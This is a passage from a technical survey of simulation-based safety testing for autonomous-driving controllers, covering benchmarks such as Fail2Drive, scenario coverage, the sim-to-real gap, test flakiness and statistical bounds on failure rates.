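Weather is harder to cover. Goyal and colleagues report that CARLA's weather settings affect only the colour cameras, leaving the other sensors and the vehicle's physics unchanged. A drive in heavy rain therefore tests how the controller handles rainy camera images, but not whether it allows for the longer stopping distance on a wet road. If the ODD includes wet roads, testers should count such a drive as full coverage of rain only if the simulation also reduces the tyres' grip.

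### Changing one thing on a familiar route

Developers often train a controller on the same kinds of CARLA scenarios that they later use to test it. A high score may then mean that the controller has learned to drive around obstacles, or only that it has memorised what CARLA's obstacles look like. Ordinary benchmark scores cannot distinguish these explanations, even with more routes of the same kinds.

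Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive to tell them apart. It has 200 short routes in 100 matched pairs. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or ordinary driving. The other adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes but keeps the same location, road and surrounding traffic. In one pair, for example, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way on the standard route, and an ordinary car takes it on the changed route. If the controller passes the familiar route and fails the changed one, the difficulty of the junction cannot explain the difference.

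The team tested seven learned controllers, with three random seeds each. The average success rate dropped by 22.8% in relative terms, or 15.0 percentage points.

| Controller | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
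| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Average | 63.0% | 48.0% | 15.0 | 22.8% |

The relative drop and the drop in percentage points can rank controllers differently. UniAD had a larger relative drop than TransFuser++ but lost half as many percentage points, because it started with a lower success rate. PlanT 2.0 was the best of the seven on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones.

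PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its failures. In one test, the traffic cones were removed from a construction site but the large warning sign remained. PlanT's score, which combines driving score and success rate on a scale up to 100, fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ showed the opposite pattern. It could sometimes handle the full construction site, but its score fell from 33 to 0 without the main warning sign. Both controllers seem to have learned to react to particular objects rather than to the lane being blocked.

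The results varied greatly with the kind of change. For the four controllers that did well on familiar routes, their combined score fell by an average of 7.2% when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing the road, and by about 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles. It fell by 53.6% when the change called for behaviour they had rarely or never seen in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. All four drove into a wall across the road, which in most cases had a picture of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ did so even though it also has lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

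Pairing the routes isolates the effect of each change, but not always the effect of its unfamiliarity. For the wall and the blocked road, the familiar route has no obstacle, so the drop combines the effect of a strange obstacle with the effect of having any obstacle. The pair with the emergency vehicle and the ordinary car is a cleaner comparison because the ego vehicle must give way on both routes. To show that the changed routes were not too hard, the team also ran a rule-based driver, which succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. This is good evidence that the routes are solvable, though the driver had access to the simulator's internal data and the team had extended it to handle the new scenarios.

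A lower score also does not always mean more dangerous driving. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when snow or stickers covered part of the sign. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line to satisfy CARLA's rule.

Fail2Drive provides strong evidence that controllers that succeed on CARLA's standard scenarios do not reliably succeed on similar ones. It does not estimate how often these controllers would fail on real roads, because the team chose unusual changes to the scenarios. The benchmark will also lose its value if developers train on it, so its rules forbid this.

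### Coverage guided by an abstract model

Software can enumerate the situations to address gaps like these. Goyal and colleagues do this in VIVAS with an abstract model of a three-lane motorway. The ego vehicle stays in the middle lane, and two other cars can accelerate, brake and change lanes. A 3 × 3 grid centred on the ego vehicle leaves eight cells for the other cars. An abstract scenario specifies which cell each car occupies at an earlier and a later moment. Two cars at two moments give 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios.

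The researchers selected 144 of these and say they removed symmetrical arrangements, but symmetry can explain only part of the reduction. Swapping the two cars and mirroring the road merge at most four scenarios into one, which would leave at least 1,024. The researchers must therefore also have judged which scenarios were interesting, and testing all 144 would cover 3.5% of the original space.

VIVAS generates a scenario by having a model checker try to prove that the two cars can never make the required moves. If they can, the model checker returns a sequence of movements as a counterexample, which VIVAS translates into a CARLA scenario. Each abstract scenario produces 12 concrete ones by combining four weather and light settings with three starting positions for the other cars. This gives up to 144 × 12 = 1,728 drives per controller.

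Some of those drives will not go as planned, because the abstract model is much simpler than CARLA. For example, its lanes have no width, and a lane change takes a single one-second step. VIVAS therefore reports two coverage figures. Abstract coverage is the share of scenarios for which the model checker found a sequence. Concrete coverage includes only those in which the cars then made the required moves in CARLA. If the ego vehicle avoids a crash but the other cars never reach their cells, the drive adds nothing to concrete coverage. This is sensible, much like setting aside vacuous passes.

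The main weakness of the approach is that someone still has to build the abstract model. In this model, the ego vehicle never changes lane, the road is straight, and there are no pedestrians. The four learned controllers in the study also drove at no more than 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour), so even complete coverage of the grid would cover only low-speed motorway driving.

### Whether a few critical cases can stand for many

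Another reply is that, instead of trying to cover everything, a tester can look for critical configurations, in which a good driver has only just enough room to act safely. A controller that copes with these should also cope with easier versions of the same situation.

Physics supports this argument in simple cases. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4.6 m/s² needs

10² / (2 × 4.6) = 10.9 metres

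to stop. If it stops for an obstacle that appears 12 metres ahead, it is also physically able to stop for one that appears 30 metres ahead. A single drive at 12 metres could then stand for all the longer distances, and the tester would not need to fill every cell of a grid.

The argument assumes that a controller never does worse when the task gets easier. An engineer may be able to confirm this for a conventional controller by reading its braking rule. Whether it holds for a learned controller is an open question, and the Fail2Drive results give reasons to doubt it. PlanT 2.0 stopped avoiding a construction site when the cones were removed, although removing them leaves a driver with no less room. In another test, it swerved widely around a mailbox that was not in its path.

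Critical configurations are therefore a good place to look for failures, but a pass in one is weaker evidence about the cases around it. A tester can check the assumption that a pass carries over to easier cases by running some of them. Yildiz and colleagues mention a method called GUARD that goes further, using a statistical model to divide a scenario's parameter space into regions so the tester does not have to choose a grid in advance. That works for quantities such as distance and speed, but it helps less with a missing cone, which nobody may have thought of as a parameter.

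### Generated worlds and valid evidence

Generative models could produce situations that no tester wrote down. One type, the driving world model, generates the next moments of a scene, often as camera images, in response to what the ego vehicle does. Its output may not match the tester's request, such as when the tester asks for a rainy night with a pedestrian crossing and the model generates a sunny afternoon with only cars.

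Cui and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage. Requested coverage counts the situations the tester asked for, realised coverage counts those that occurred, and valid coverage counts only those that occurred in a plausible drive that was not a duplicate. Suppose a tester requests 20 kinds of situation. If 16 occur, but four of them only in drives with impossible physics, realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

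The researchers examined 1,219 events from TeraSim, a tool that generates dangerous traffic in the conventional simulator SUMO. They classified 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid dangerous situations, and 690 (57%) as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a gap in the map. Counting every event as valid would have more than doubled the apparent evidence.

Choosing events only for coverage made the problem worse. When the researchers selected 100 events to cover as many categories as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their own method, which also accounts for risk and realism, selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with a slightly lower coverage score (0.229 instead of 0.243). The lack of artefacts is expected, since the method deducts points for events that look like them. The more important result is that the selection with the higher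 coverage score contained far fewer valid failures.

Cui and colleagues also tried a real generative system, DriveArena, in which one model produces the camera images and a learned planner drives. They made 360 requests, with prompts such as fog at dawn with cyclists, and got 304 complete drives and 56 partial ones. When they requested five-second drives, 174 of 180 were complete, but only 130 of 180 were complete when they requested 7.5 seconds. For one planner and prompt, the longer drives contained no response from the planner, so they provided no evidence about its safety. A complete drive also does not prove that the images showed fog, and the researchers do not present the result as a test of realism.

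Someone also has to decide which events are valid. In a check of 141 events, only 41% of the initial labels exactly matched the researchers' reviewed labels. Most of the disagreement was about what counts as a duplicate, while the artefact labels all matched. The count of artefacts is therefore more reliable than the count of distinct failures.

Cui and colleagues suggest that testers stop when new drives add little valid coverage, reveal no new kinds of failure and barely change the estimated failure rate. In one experiment, their method reached this point after 66 drives. The rule helps testers decide when more drives from a particular generator would add little information. But if the generator never puts an animal in the road, testers could reach the stopping point without testing how the controller responds to one.

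## Whether simulated results hold on real vehicles

Even a test set that covers the whole ODD can give wrong results, because a simulated car, road and camera only approximate the real ones. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and with a real vehicle. It can produce false confidence, where the controller passes only in simulation, or a false alarm, where it fails only in simulation. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but false confidence is usually worse because they have no reason to investigate a pass.

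### Six sources of the reality gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The following table gives invented examples of how each component alone could reverse the test result.

| Component | False confidence | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The simulated road is level, but the real one slopes down to the crossing. | The simulated map has a hole in the road surface, and the car makes an emergency stop. |
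| Other road users | Simulated pedestrians always wait for the car. | A simulated driver never brakes and hits the ego vehicle from behind. |
| Sensing | Low sun never dazzles the simulated camera. | The controller mistakes a crudely drawn shadow for an obstacle and swerves. |
| Localisation | The simulator supplies the car's exact position, but the real receiver is half a metre out. | The simulated satellite signal is noisier than the real one, and the car wanders out of its lane. |
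| Actuation | The simulated brakes grip at once, but the real ones take a moment. | The simulated car turns more sharply than the real one and clips a kerb. |
| Computing hardware | The simulator waits for a slow controller, but real traffic does not. | An overloaded test computer delays commands that the car's own computer would send on time. |

Computing hardware matters for CARLA tests because synchronous mode, which helps make runs repeatable, also hides slow calculations. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4.6 m/s² stops in 10.9 metres, so in synchronous mode it stops just short of an obstacle that appears 12 metres ahead. If the real car's computer needs 0.2 seconds to turn the camera image into a brake command, the car travels 2 metres before it starts to brake, and hits the obstacle. A tester can add this delay to the simulation, but has to measure it on the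 car's hardware first.

Research on the gap covers these components unevenly. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018, of which 84 dealt with perception alone and 21 with actuation alone. None had localisation as its main subject, although seven examined it in some form. Only two of the studies that tried to narrow the gap modelled the timing of the computing hardware.

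### From simulated drives to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) was an early direct test of whether simulation verdicts on a formal rule hold for a real car. It used the Scenic scenario with the hesitating pedestrian and a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu that detects obstacles with neural networks. The rule was that the centre of the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian.

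The team built a simulated copy of GoMentum, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. They ran 1,294 tests on this copy in the LGSVL simulator, and about 2% broke the rule. They chose seven of these tests for the real track: two that had failed, three "marginal" ones that had passed with parameter values close to those of failures, and two that had passed safely. They made 23 runs on the track, using a pulley system to pull a pedestrian dummy across the road.

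| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Runs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but marginal | 3 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Safe | 2 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). The results are good evidence that simulation can find tests worth running on a track, because five of the eight runs of tests chosen for failing in simulation also broke the rule on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted is weaker, since only five runs came from tests that were not marginal.

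The marginal test, the only one that was safe in simulation but failed on the track, also shows a limit of robustness scores. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, which gives a score of 5.85 − 2.5 = 3.35 metres. One of the two tests classed as safe had a lower score, 2.95 metres. Yet on one track run of the marginal test, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The score did not indicate this risk, but the failures at nearby parameter values did. To judge how fragile a pass is, testers should therefore check neighbouring parameter values as well as the score.

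Some of the disagreement came from the track procedure and the choice of limit rather than the simulator. In five track runs of another marginal test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. One run broke the rule by only 6 centimetres, so with a limit of 2.4 metres, four of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation would also have been unsafe on the track, instead of five.

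To separate such variation from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. A path that is 1 metre off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The average distance between a real path and its simulations was between 5 and 11, while simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4. If the distance were small enough, a temporal-logic guarantee would carry over from simulation to the road, but the researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for this.

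They attributed four of the six violations on the track to Apollo's planning, which switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining case, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. These findings explain why the car drove unsafely, but not which component of the simulation was responsible when the verdicts differed.

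### The same tests with real and simulated parts

Later work has gone further in tracing the causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the simulated parts of a test with real ones in stages. They used a small model car on indoor tracks a few metres across, and compared four kinds of test:

- in a software-in-the-loop test, the car and its sensors are both simulated, as in an ordinary CARLA test;
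- in a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves but the controller receives simulated sensor data;
- in a mixed-reality test, the real car moves and the controller receives real sensor data with simulated objects inserted;
- in a physical test, everything is real.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end steering network of NVIDIA's Dave-2 design, trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images. The other was a modular system that grouped points measured by a depth sensor to find obstacles, then used conventional software to plan a path around them. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The next table lists the number of failures in each set of runs. The researchers did not run vehicle-in-the-loop tests in the unfamiliar room.

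| System and layout | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
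| Modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator wrongly predicted that the end-to-end network would fail at the bend and succeed in the unfamiliar room. The failure at the bend persisted when the real car replaced the simulated one but disappeared when real images replaced the simulated ones, so the simulated images almost certainly caused it. In the unfamiliar room, the network failed on the real car against a background it had not seen in training. The simulator's visuals stayed the same, which probably hid this difficulty.

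For the modular system, the simulated results at the bend were too optimistic. To find out why, the researchers bypassed the perception module and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. Failures in the physical tests then fell from 4 of 8 to 0 of 8. The planner could do the task, but the real sensor had detected the obstacles too late. Tests of planners such as PlanT 2.0, which receives exact positions from the simulator, do not cover this kind of error.

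The simulated car also moved quite differently from the real one. With the same steering commands, its left turns had a radius 45% too small, and with the same throttle it travelled 30% too far. Despite these large errors, both cars passed every run when the planner knew where the obstacles were. Whether an error in the vehicle model changes a verdict depends on the rule and its margin. These errors might well have changed the verdict for a rule about stopping distance.

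Simulated and physical tests can also produce the same number of failures but in different places. In the mixed-reality tests, the modular system hit obstacles at the same place as in the physical tests but left its lane at slightly different places. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, it failed at a different obstacle. An engineer diagnosing the fault from those two failures could have looked in the wrong place.

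The study has only a few runs of each kind, and a small car on an indoor track lacks much of the physics of a full-size one. The researchers say their simulator's simple graphics may have widened the gap, but they still expect similar problems, of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles. That seems reasonable for the kinds of error they found, but their failure rates should not be applied to road cars. The comparison also used simpler pass criteria than the 2020 track study, so it offers an explanation of why verdicts change but does not repeat the full-size test of a temporal-logic rule.

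Mixed reality came closest to the physical results in every layout, but it needs a real vehicle and runs in real time, so it cannot replace the thousands of simulated drives in a falsification search. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using software-in-the-loop tests for early coverage, vehicle-in-the-loop tests to refine the controls, and mixed reality to check perception.

### Why a realistic image does not settle the verdict

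Making simulated images look more real might narrow the gap, and the 2025 experiments give some support to this. The researchers compared images using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical images. Fully simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Mixed reality also gave better verdicts. But much of each mixed-reality image is a real photograph, so the experiments do not show how realistic a fully simulated image would have to be.

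A similarity score also cannot predict whether a particular verdict will be right. Images from the same simulator led to a correct verdict for the end-to-end network on the straights, a false alarm at the bend and false confidence in the unfamiliar room. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that a difference in the images affects the verdict only if it changes how the controller drives, and if that change is large enough to alter the verdict. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because images that look alike to people can still produce different responses inside a network, and a small timing difference can reverse a verdict when the car is close to a limit.

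Improving the simulated image can even make the test verdict less accurate if it removes an error that was offsetting another. Suppose an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

| | Delay before braking | Braking | Total stopping distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 0.2 s | 4.6 m/s² | 2 + 10.9 = 12.9 m | Fails |
| Simulator with poor images and strong brakes | 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 4 + 8.3 = 12.3 m | Fails |
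| Same simulator with realistic images | 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 2 + 8.3 = 10.3 m | Passes |

In this invented example, the simulator's poor images delay detection, which happens to offset its overly strong brakes. Correcting only the images would make the car seem safer than it is.

Studies of the gap seldom trace how an error affects the final verdict. Of the 235 studies in the mapping, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and some of these also measure it. The reviewers sorted the main measurements into four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three use all four. Only eight report a pass/fail or disengagement rate, the kind of result closest to a verdict.

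These numbers reflect what researchers chose to measure, not how large the gap is. A study that claims only to have improved a lidar model may need just one family of measurements. Many of the studies, 132 in all, compared simulation directly with reality in some form. The mapping could not establish how many studies traced a difference in the images through to a changed verdict, but it does show that a developer who cites research on simulator realism will often have to supply evidence about verdicts separately.

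### Repeated runs and other simulators

Before comparing a simulated result with a real one, a tester should check that repeating the simulation gives the same result. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Flakiness is separate from the reality gap, but it makes the gap harder to measure.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) examined repeated CARLA runs with pedestrians and vehicles. Under some conditions, road users strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path. For comparison, the lane-keeping budget in the study by Ghalan and colleagues was 66.8 centimetres. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only if the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the test ended at the first collision. Running many simulations at once to save time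 may therefore make them less repeatable.

Estimates of how often this changes verdicts differ widely. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) observed only 1% to 5% in its own tests, depending on the definition of failure. The rate probably depends heavily on how many drives end close to the limit, because a difference of a few centimetres doesn't change the verdict when a car clears an obstacle by three metres.

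Some variation between runs is hard to spot afterwards. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene. Two runs with identical settings may therefore contain different traffic. The controller can also cause variation, which fixing the simulator's random seed would not remove. LGSVL was deterministic in the 2020 track study, so Fremont and colleagues attributed the differences between repeated simulations to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

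*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a falsification search that runs each test only once may pursue a failure that does not recur. Repeating each test and reporting the number of failures shows how often the failure occurs. A controller that hits a pedestrian in three runs out of ten has a problem that a tester should report, so the common remedy of discarding flaky tests is a poor policy for safety testing, although it makes sense when building a clean dataset. Repetition cannot correct a modelling error, such as inaccurate simulated brakes, because every run uses the same model.

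Running the test in a second simulator may reveal such an error if the two simulators model the brakes differently. If the verdicts disagree, at least one is wrong about the real car, provided that the tests were equivalent and the results repeatable. Agreement is less informative, because two simulators can share a tyre model or the same scripted pedestrians and so make the same mistake.

Controllers trained in the CARLA simulator have been difficult to test elsewhere because their software depends on CARLA's sensors, coordinates and clock. In *PCLA-Bridge*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026) describe a tool that supplies these without running CARLA. They used it to run eight unmodified learned controllers on two routes in each of three other simulators: MetaDrive, AWSIM and AlpaSim.

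High scores in CARLA did not guarantee that a controller would drive well in another simulator. SimLingo succeeded on 79% of the familiar routes in Fail2Drive but covered 0 and 11 metres on the two AWSIM routes. TransFuser v5 went the farthest of the eight controllers on one AWSIM route, at 163 metres, but the least far on one AlpaSim route, at 13 metres.

The reason for these differences is less clear. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that they reflect how portable each controller is, since all eight had done well in CARLA. But AlpaSim supplies no lidar data, so TransFuser v5, which uses lidar, ran there with an empty lidar input. Each simulator also needed its own adapter to convert positions and commands, and the team corrected a sign error in one adapter during development. When a controller stands still, the cause may therefore be unfamiliar images or a mistake in the adapter.

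The team also fed real recordings from the nuScenes dataset to a controller trained in CARLA. It steered correctly through a left turn but gave almost no throttle. This was an open-loop test, so it cannot show what would have happened once the car had moved. Formal rules could miss this problem, because a car that barely moves will satisfy most rules about speed and distance. A tester would need a rule about progress to detect it. The researchers have not yet tried the tool on a physical vehicle.

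### Validating a simulator for one rule

The most direct way to validate a simulator for a given rule is to run matched tests in simulation and on a track, then count how often each of the four possible pairs of verdicts occurs. The track study by Fremont and colleagues is an example for the 2.5-metre pedestrian rule.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 14 (agreement) | 1 (false confidence) |
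| **Fails in simulation** | 3 (false alarm) | 5 (agreement) |

The simulated and track verdicts agree in 19 of 23 runs (83%). This figure is less informative than the separate error rates, because a simulator that passes every drive will agree with reality 98% of the time if the controller breaks a rule in only 2% of real tests. One of the 15 simulated passes failed on the track (7%), and three of the eight simulated failures passed (38%). Simulation missed one of the six violations that occurred on the track (17%).

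All these rates depend on how the testers chose the scenarios. In the original set of simulated tests, only about 20 in every 1,000 broke the rule. If the rates from the track applied to all 1,000, about 13 of the 20 simulated failures and 65 of the 980 simulated passes would fail on a real car. Simulation would then miss 65 of 78 violations, or 83%, instead of 17%. The 83% figure is not a realistic estimate, because 10 of the 15 simulated-safe runs came from marginal tests, but it shows that when nearly every simulated test passes, the passes can account for most real failures even if only a small share of them fail on a real car. A validation should therefore report results for randomly drawn scenarios separately from results for scenarios chosen because they lie near the limit.

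The simulated and track drives in each pair must also use the same controller, formula and limit. The rule's precondition has to hold in both drives, because otherwise two vacuous passes would count as agreement. The tester should measure what happened on the track, such as when the dummy started to move, and simulate those values instead of the planned ones. Repeating both drives would show how much of the disagreement comes from chance.

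*SimVerity* (2026), which covers agents in general, not just driving, measures agreement between simulation and deployment separately for each property and examines how often a simulated pass becomes a failure in deployment. It also allows abstention. In driving, a tester could give no verdict when a car clears a pedestrian by less than the simulator's known error. This would reduce false confidence in close cases but leave more cases to test on a track.

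The result would apply only to conditions like those in the comparison. Agreement on a dry track in daylight does not validate the simulator for rain at night, and no comparison can reveal failures in types of scenario the tests omit. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that retraining the controller or replacing a sensor model can make earlier comparisons outdated.

The staff time needed depends mostly on how many rules and conditions a developer wants to validate. In the 2020 study, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for around 25 runs. At that rate, 200 runs for the pedestrian rule would take about four and a half days, which a car manufacturer could easily manage. Repeating them for every rule, in every kind of weather and after every retraining would be much harder, so developers will probably have to limit such comparisons to the rules whose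 violation would do the most harm.

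## What a run of passes says about the failure rate

A controller that violates a rule in one drive out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing all of 300 randomly drawn drives. Passing every drive therefore never shows that the failure rate is zero, even if the simulator reproduces the real vehicle perfectly. It can support an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many drives there were and how the tester chose them.

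### The limit after n passes

Let p be the probability that a drive violates the rule. If the drives are independent, the controller passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent drives all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 26% after 10 passes, about 1% after 300, and about 0.1% after 3,000. Lowering it to one in a million requires 3 million passes, which would take one machine nearly two years at 20 seconds per drive.

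The 95% means that a controller with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 300 drives. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 1%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that such a test limits how often an unacceptable system passes by luck, but does not measure how good the system is.

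A statement about the probable failure rate requires Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what the tester believed about the rate before the test. A flat prior, which favours no failure rate over another, gives the same limit of about 3/n. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives a limit of about 1.9/n. The difference comes entirely from the prior, because the drives are the same. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn knowledge about earlier vehicles into a better one.

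The tester also has to choose the number of drives in advance. A controller that fails in exactly 1% of drives has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 in a row. If it fails once in those 300, the tester might extend the test to 474 drives and allow one failure in total. That would have been a valid test if the tester had planned it from the start, but extending the test after a failure gives the controller a second way to pass and raises its chance of passing to 7.5%.

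Sequential tests let a tester check the results continuously, because their stopping rules account for the repeated checks. They are most useful when a few failures occur and the tester would otherwise have to start again, but they do little to shorten a test without failures. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Wald's test, the best known, can be shorter than the zero-failure test at 99% confidence only if the tester accepts more than about a 92% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target.

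### Drives that are not random draws

The 3/n limit assumes that the drives are independent, that they come from the distribution of situations the vehicle will meet, and that the controller does not change.

Near-copies of a scenario are not independent tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle drove. If a controller passed all 52, treating them as independent would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 5.6% on its failure rate. Counting only the four distinct scenarios would raise the limit to 53%.

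Hand-picked scenarios break the second assumption. If a tester draws 300 drives at random from CARLA's standard scenarios, the 1% limit applies only to further draws from those scenarios, not to driving in a city where half the difficult situations are missing from them.

The formula also does not apply to falsification, because the search does not draw its parameter values at random. Three hundred passes in a thorough search may well be more reassuring than 300 passes in randomly drawn tests, but the formula cannot convert them into a failure rate, since the search may have concentrated on the wrong part of the parameter space.

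Retraining changes the controller, so passes by the old version no longer count towards n. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to software can shift its behaviour significantly, though an engineer may have good reason to think a given small update is harmless.

Vacuous passes do not count towards n either. If a controller passes 300 drives but a pedestrian crosses in only eight of them, the upper limit on its failure rate with crossing pedestrians is 31%.

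### Why road tests need billions of kilometres

The same reasoning works for distances. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, includes an example that requires a distance of

−ln(α) / A

without a harmful event. Here A is the highest acceptable number of events per kilometre and α is the accepted chance that an inadequate system passes. The formula assumes a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. At 67% confidence, the level in the standard's example, the test must cover 1.1 times the acceptable distance between events. At 95% it must cover 3.0 times that distance, and at 99% 4.6 times.

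Human drivers on German motorways have about one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does better would therefore take about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. Yet the published requirement, which Ghalan and colleagues still cited in 2026, is 6.62 billion kilometres.

A vehicle twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 fatal accidents over 2 billion kilometres, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows none. It would have to be about 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to pass half the time. A longer test gives a good vehicle a fair chance of passing because it can allow some accidents and still reject unsafe vehicles, as the following table shows for 95% confidence.

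| Fatal accidents allowed | Distance required | Chance that a vehicle twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 billion km | 22% |
| 2 | 4.17 billion km | 39% |
| 4 | 6.06 billion km | 52% |
| 5 | 6.96 billion km | 57% |

The published calculation assumes a vehicle about twice as safe as human drivers and uses a target of a 50% chance of passing. The required distance is 6.62 billion kilometres, ten times the human average between fatal accidents. That round multiple falls between the last two rows of the table. A thousand cars driving day and night at 100 kilometres per hour would need about seven and a half years to cover the distance.

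Safer roads require a longer test, so a developer who starts with motorways because they are easier to drive faces a harder statistical test. Fatal accidents are more frequent across all German roads than on motorways, averaging one per 210 million kilometres, and the same factor of ten gives a test distance of 2.1 billion kilometres.

### Ways to shorten a road test

Fatal accidents are rare, so developers try to draw conclusions from more frequent events. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for using such events to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

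One method shortens the test by counting hazardous actions instead of the harm they may cause. Suppose an emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, one in ten of these unwanted brakings happens with another vehicle close behind, and one in five of those leads to a collision. On average, 50 unwanted brakings then cause one collision, so the developer can set a limit for unwanted brakings that is 50 times the limit for collisions, which makes the test 50 times shorter. However, the two fractions may depend on the system, for example if it brakes without reason mostly in dense traffic.

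A similar calculation can turn the results of simulated rule tests into a failure rate per kilometre. Suppose recordings show, with 97.5% confidence, that the vehicle meets at most two crossing pedestrians per 100 kilometres. Suppose also that it gives way in all 368 independent simulated encounters, which limits its failure rate in such encounters to 1%, again with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most 0.02 failures per 100 kilometres, or one per 5,000 kilometres. The confidence in this result is at least 95%, because the two 2.5% error probabilities add up to 5%. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy and on whether the simulated pedestrians resemble those in the recordings.

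Extreme value analysis estimates the collision rate from near misses. An engineer records a quantity such as the smallest gap in each encounter, fits a statistical distribution to the most dangerous values, and extrapolates to a gap of zero. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others in which this method needed much less driving than a zero-failure test would, and predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. However, the predictions depended heavily on which measure of danger the researchers used. Extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, which is doubtful for a learned controller that keeps generous gaps and then fails to recognise a vehicle at all.

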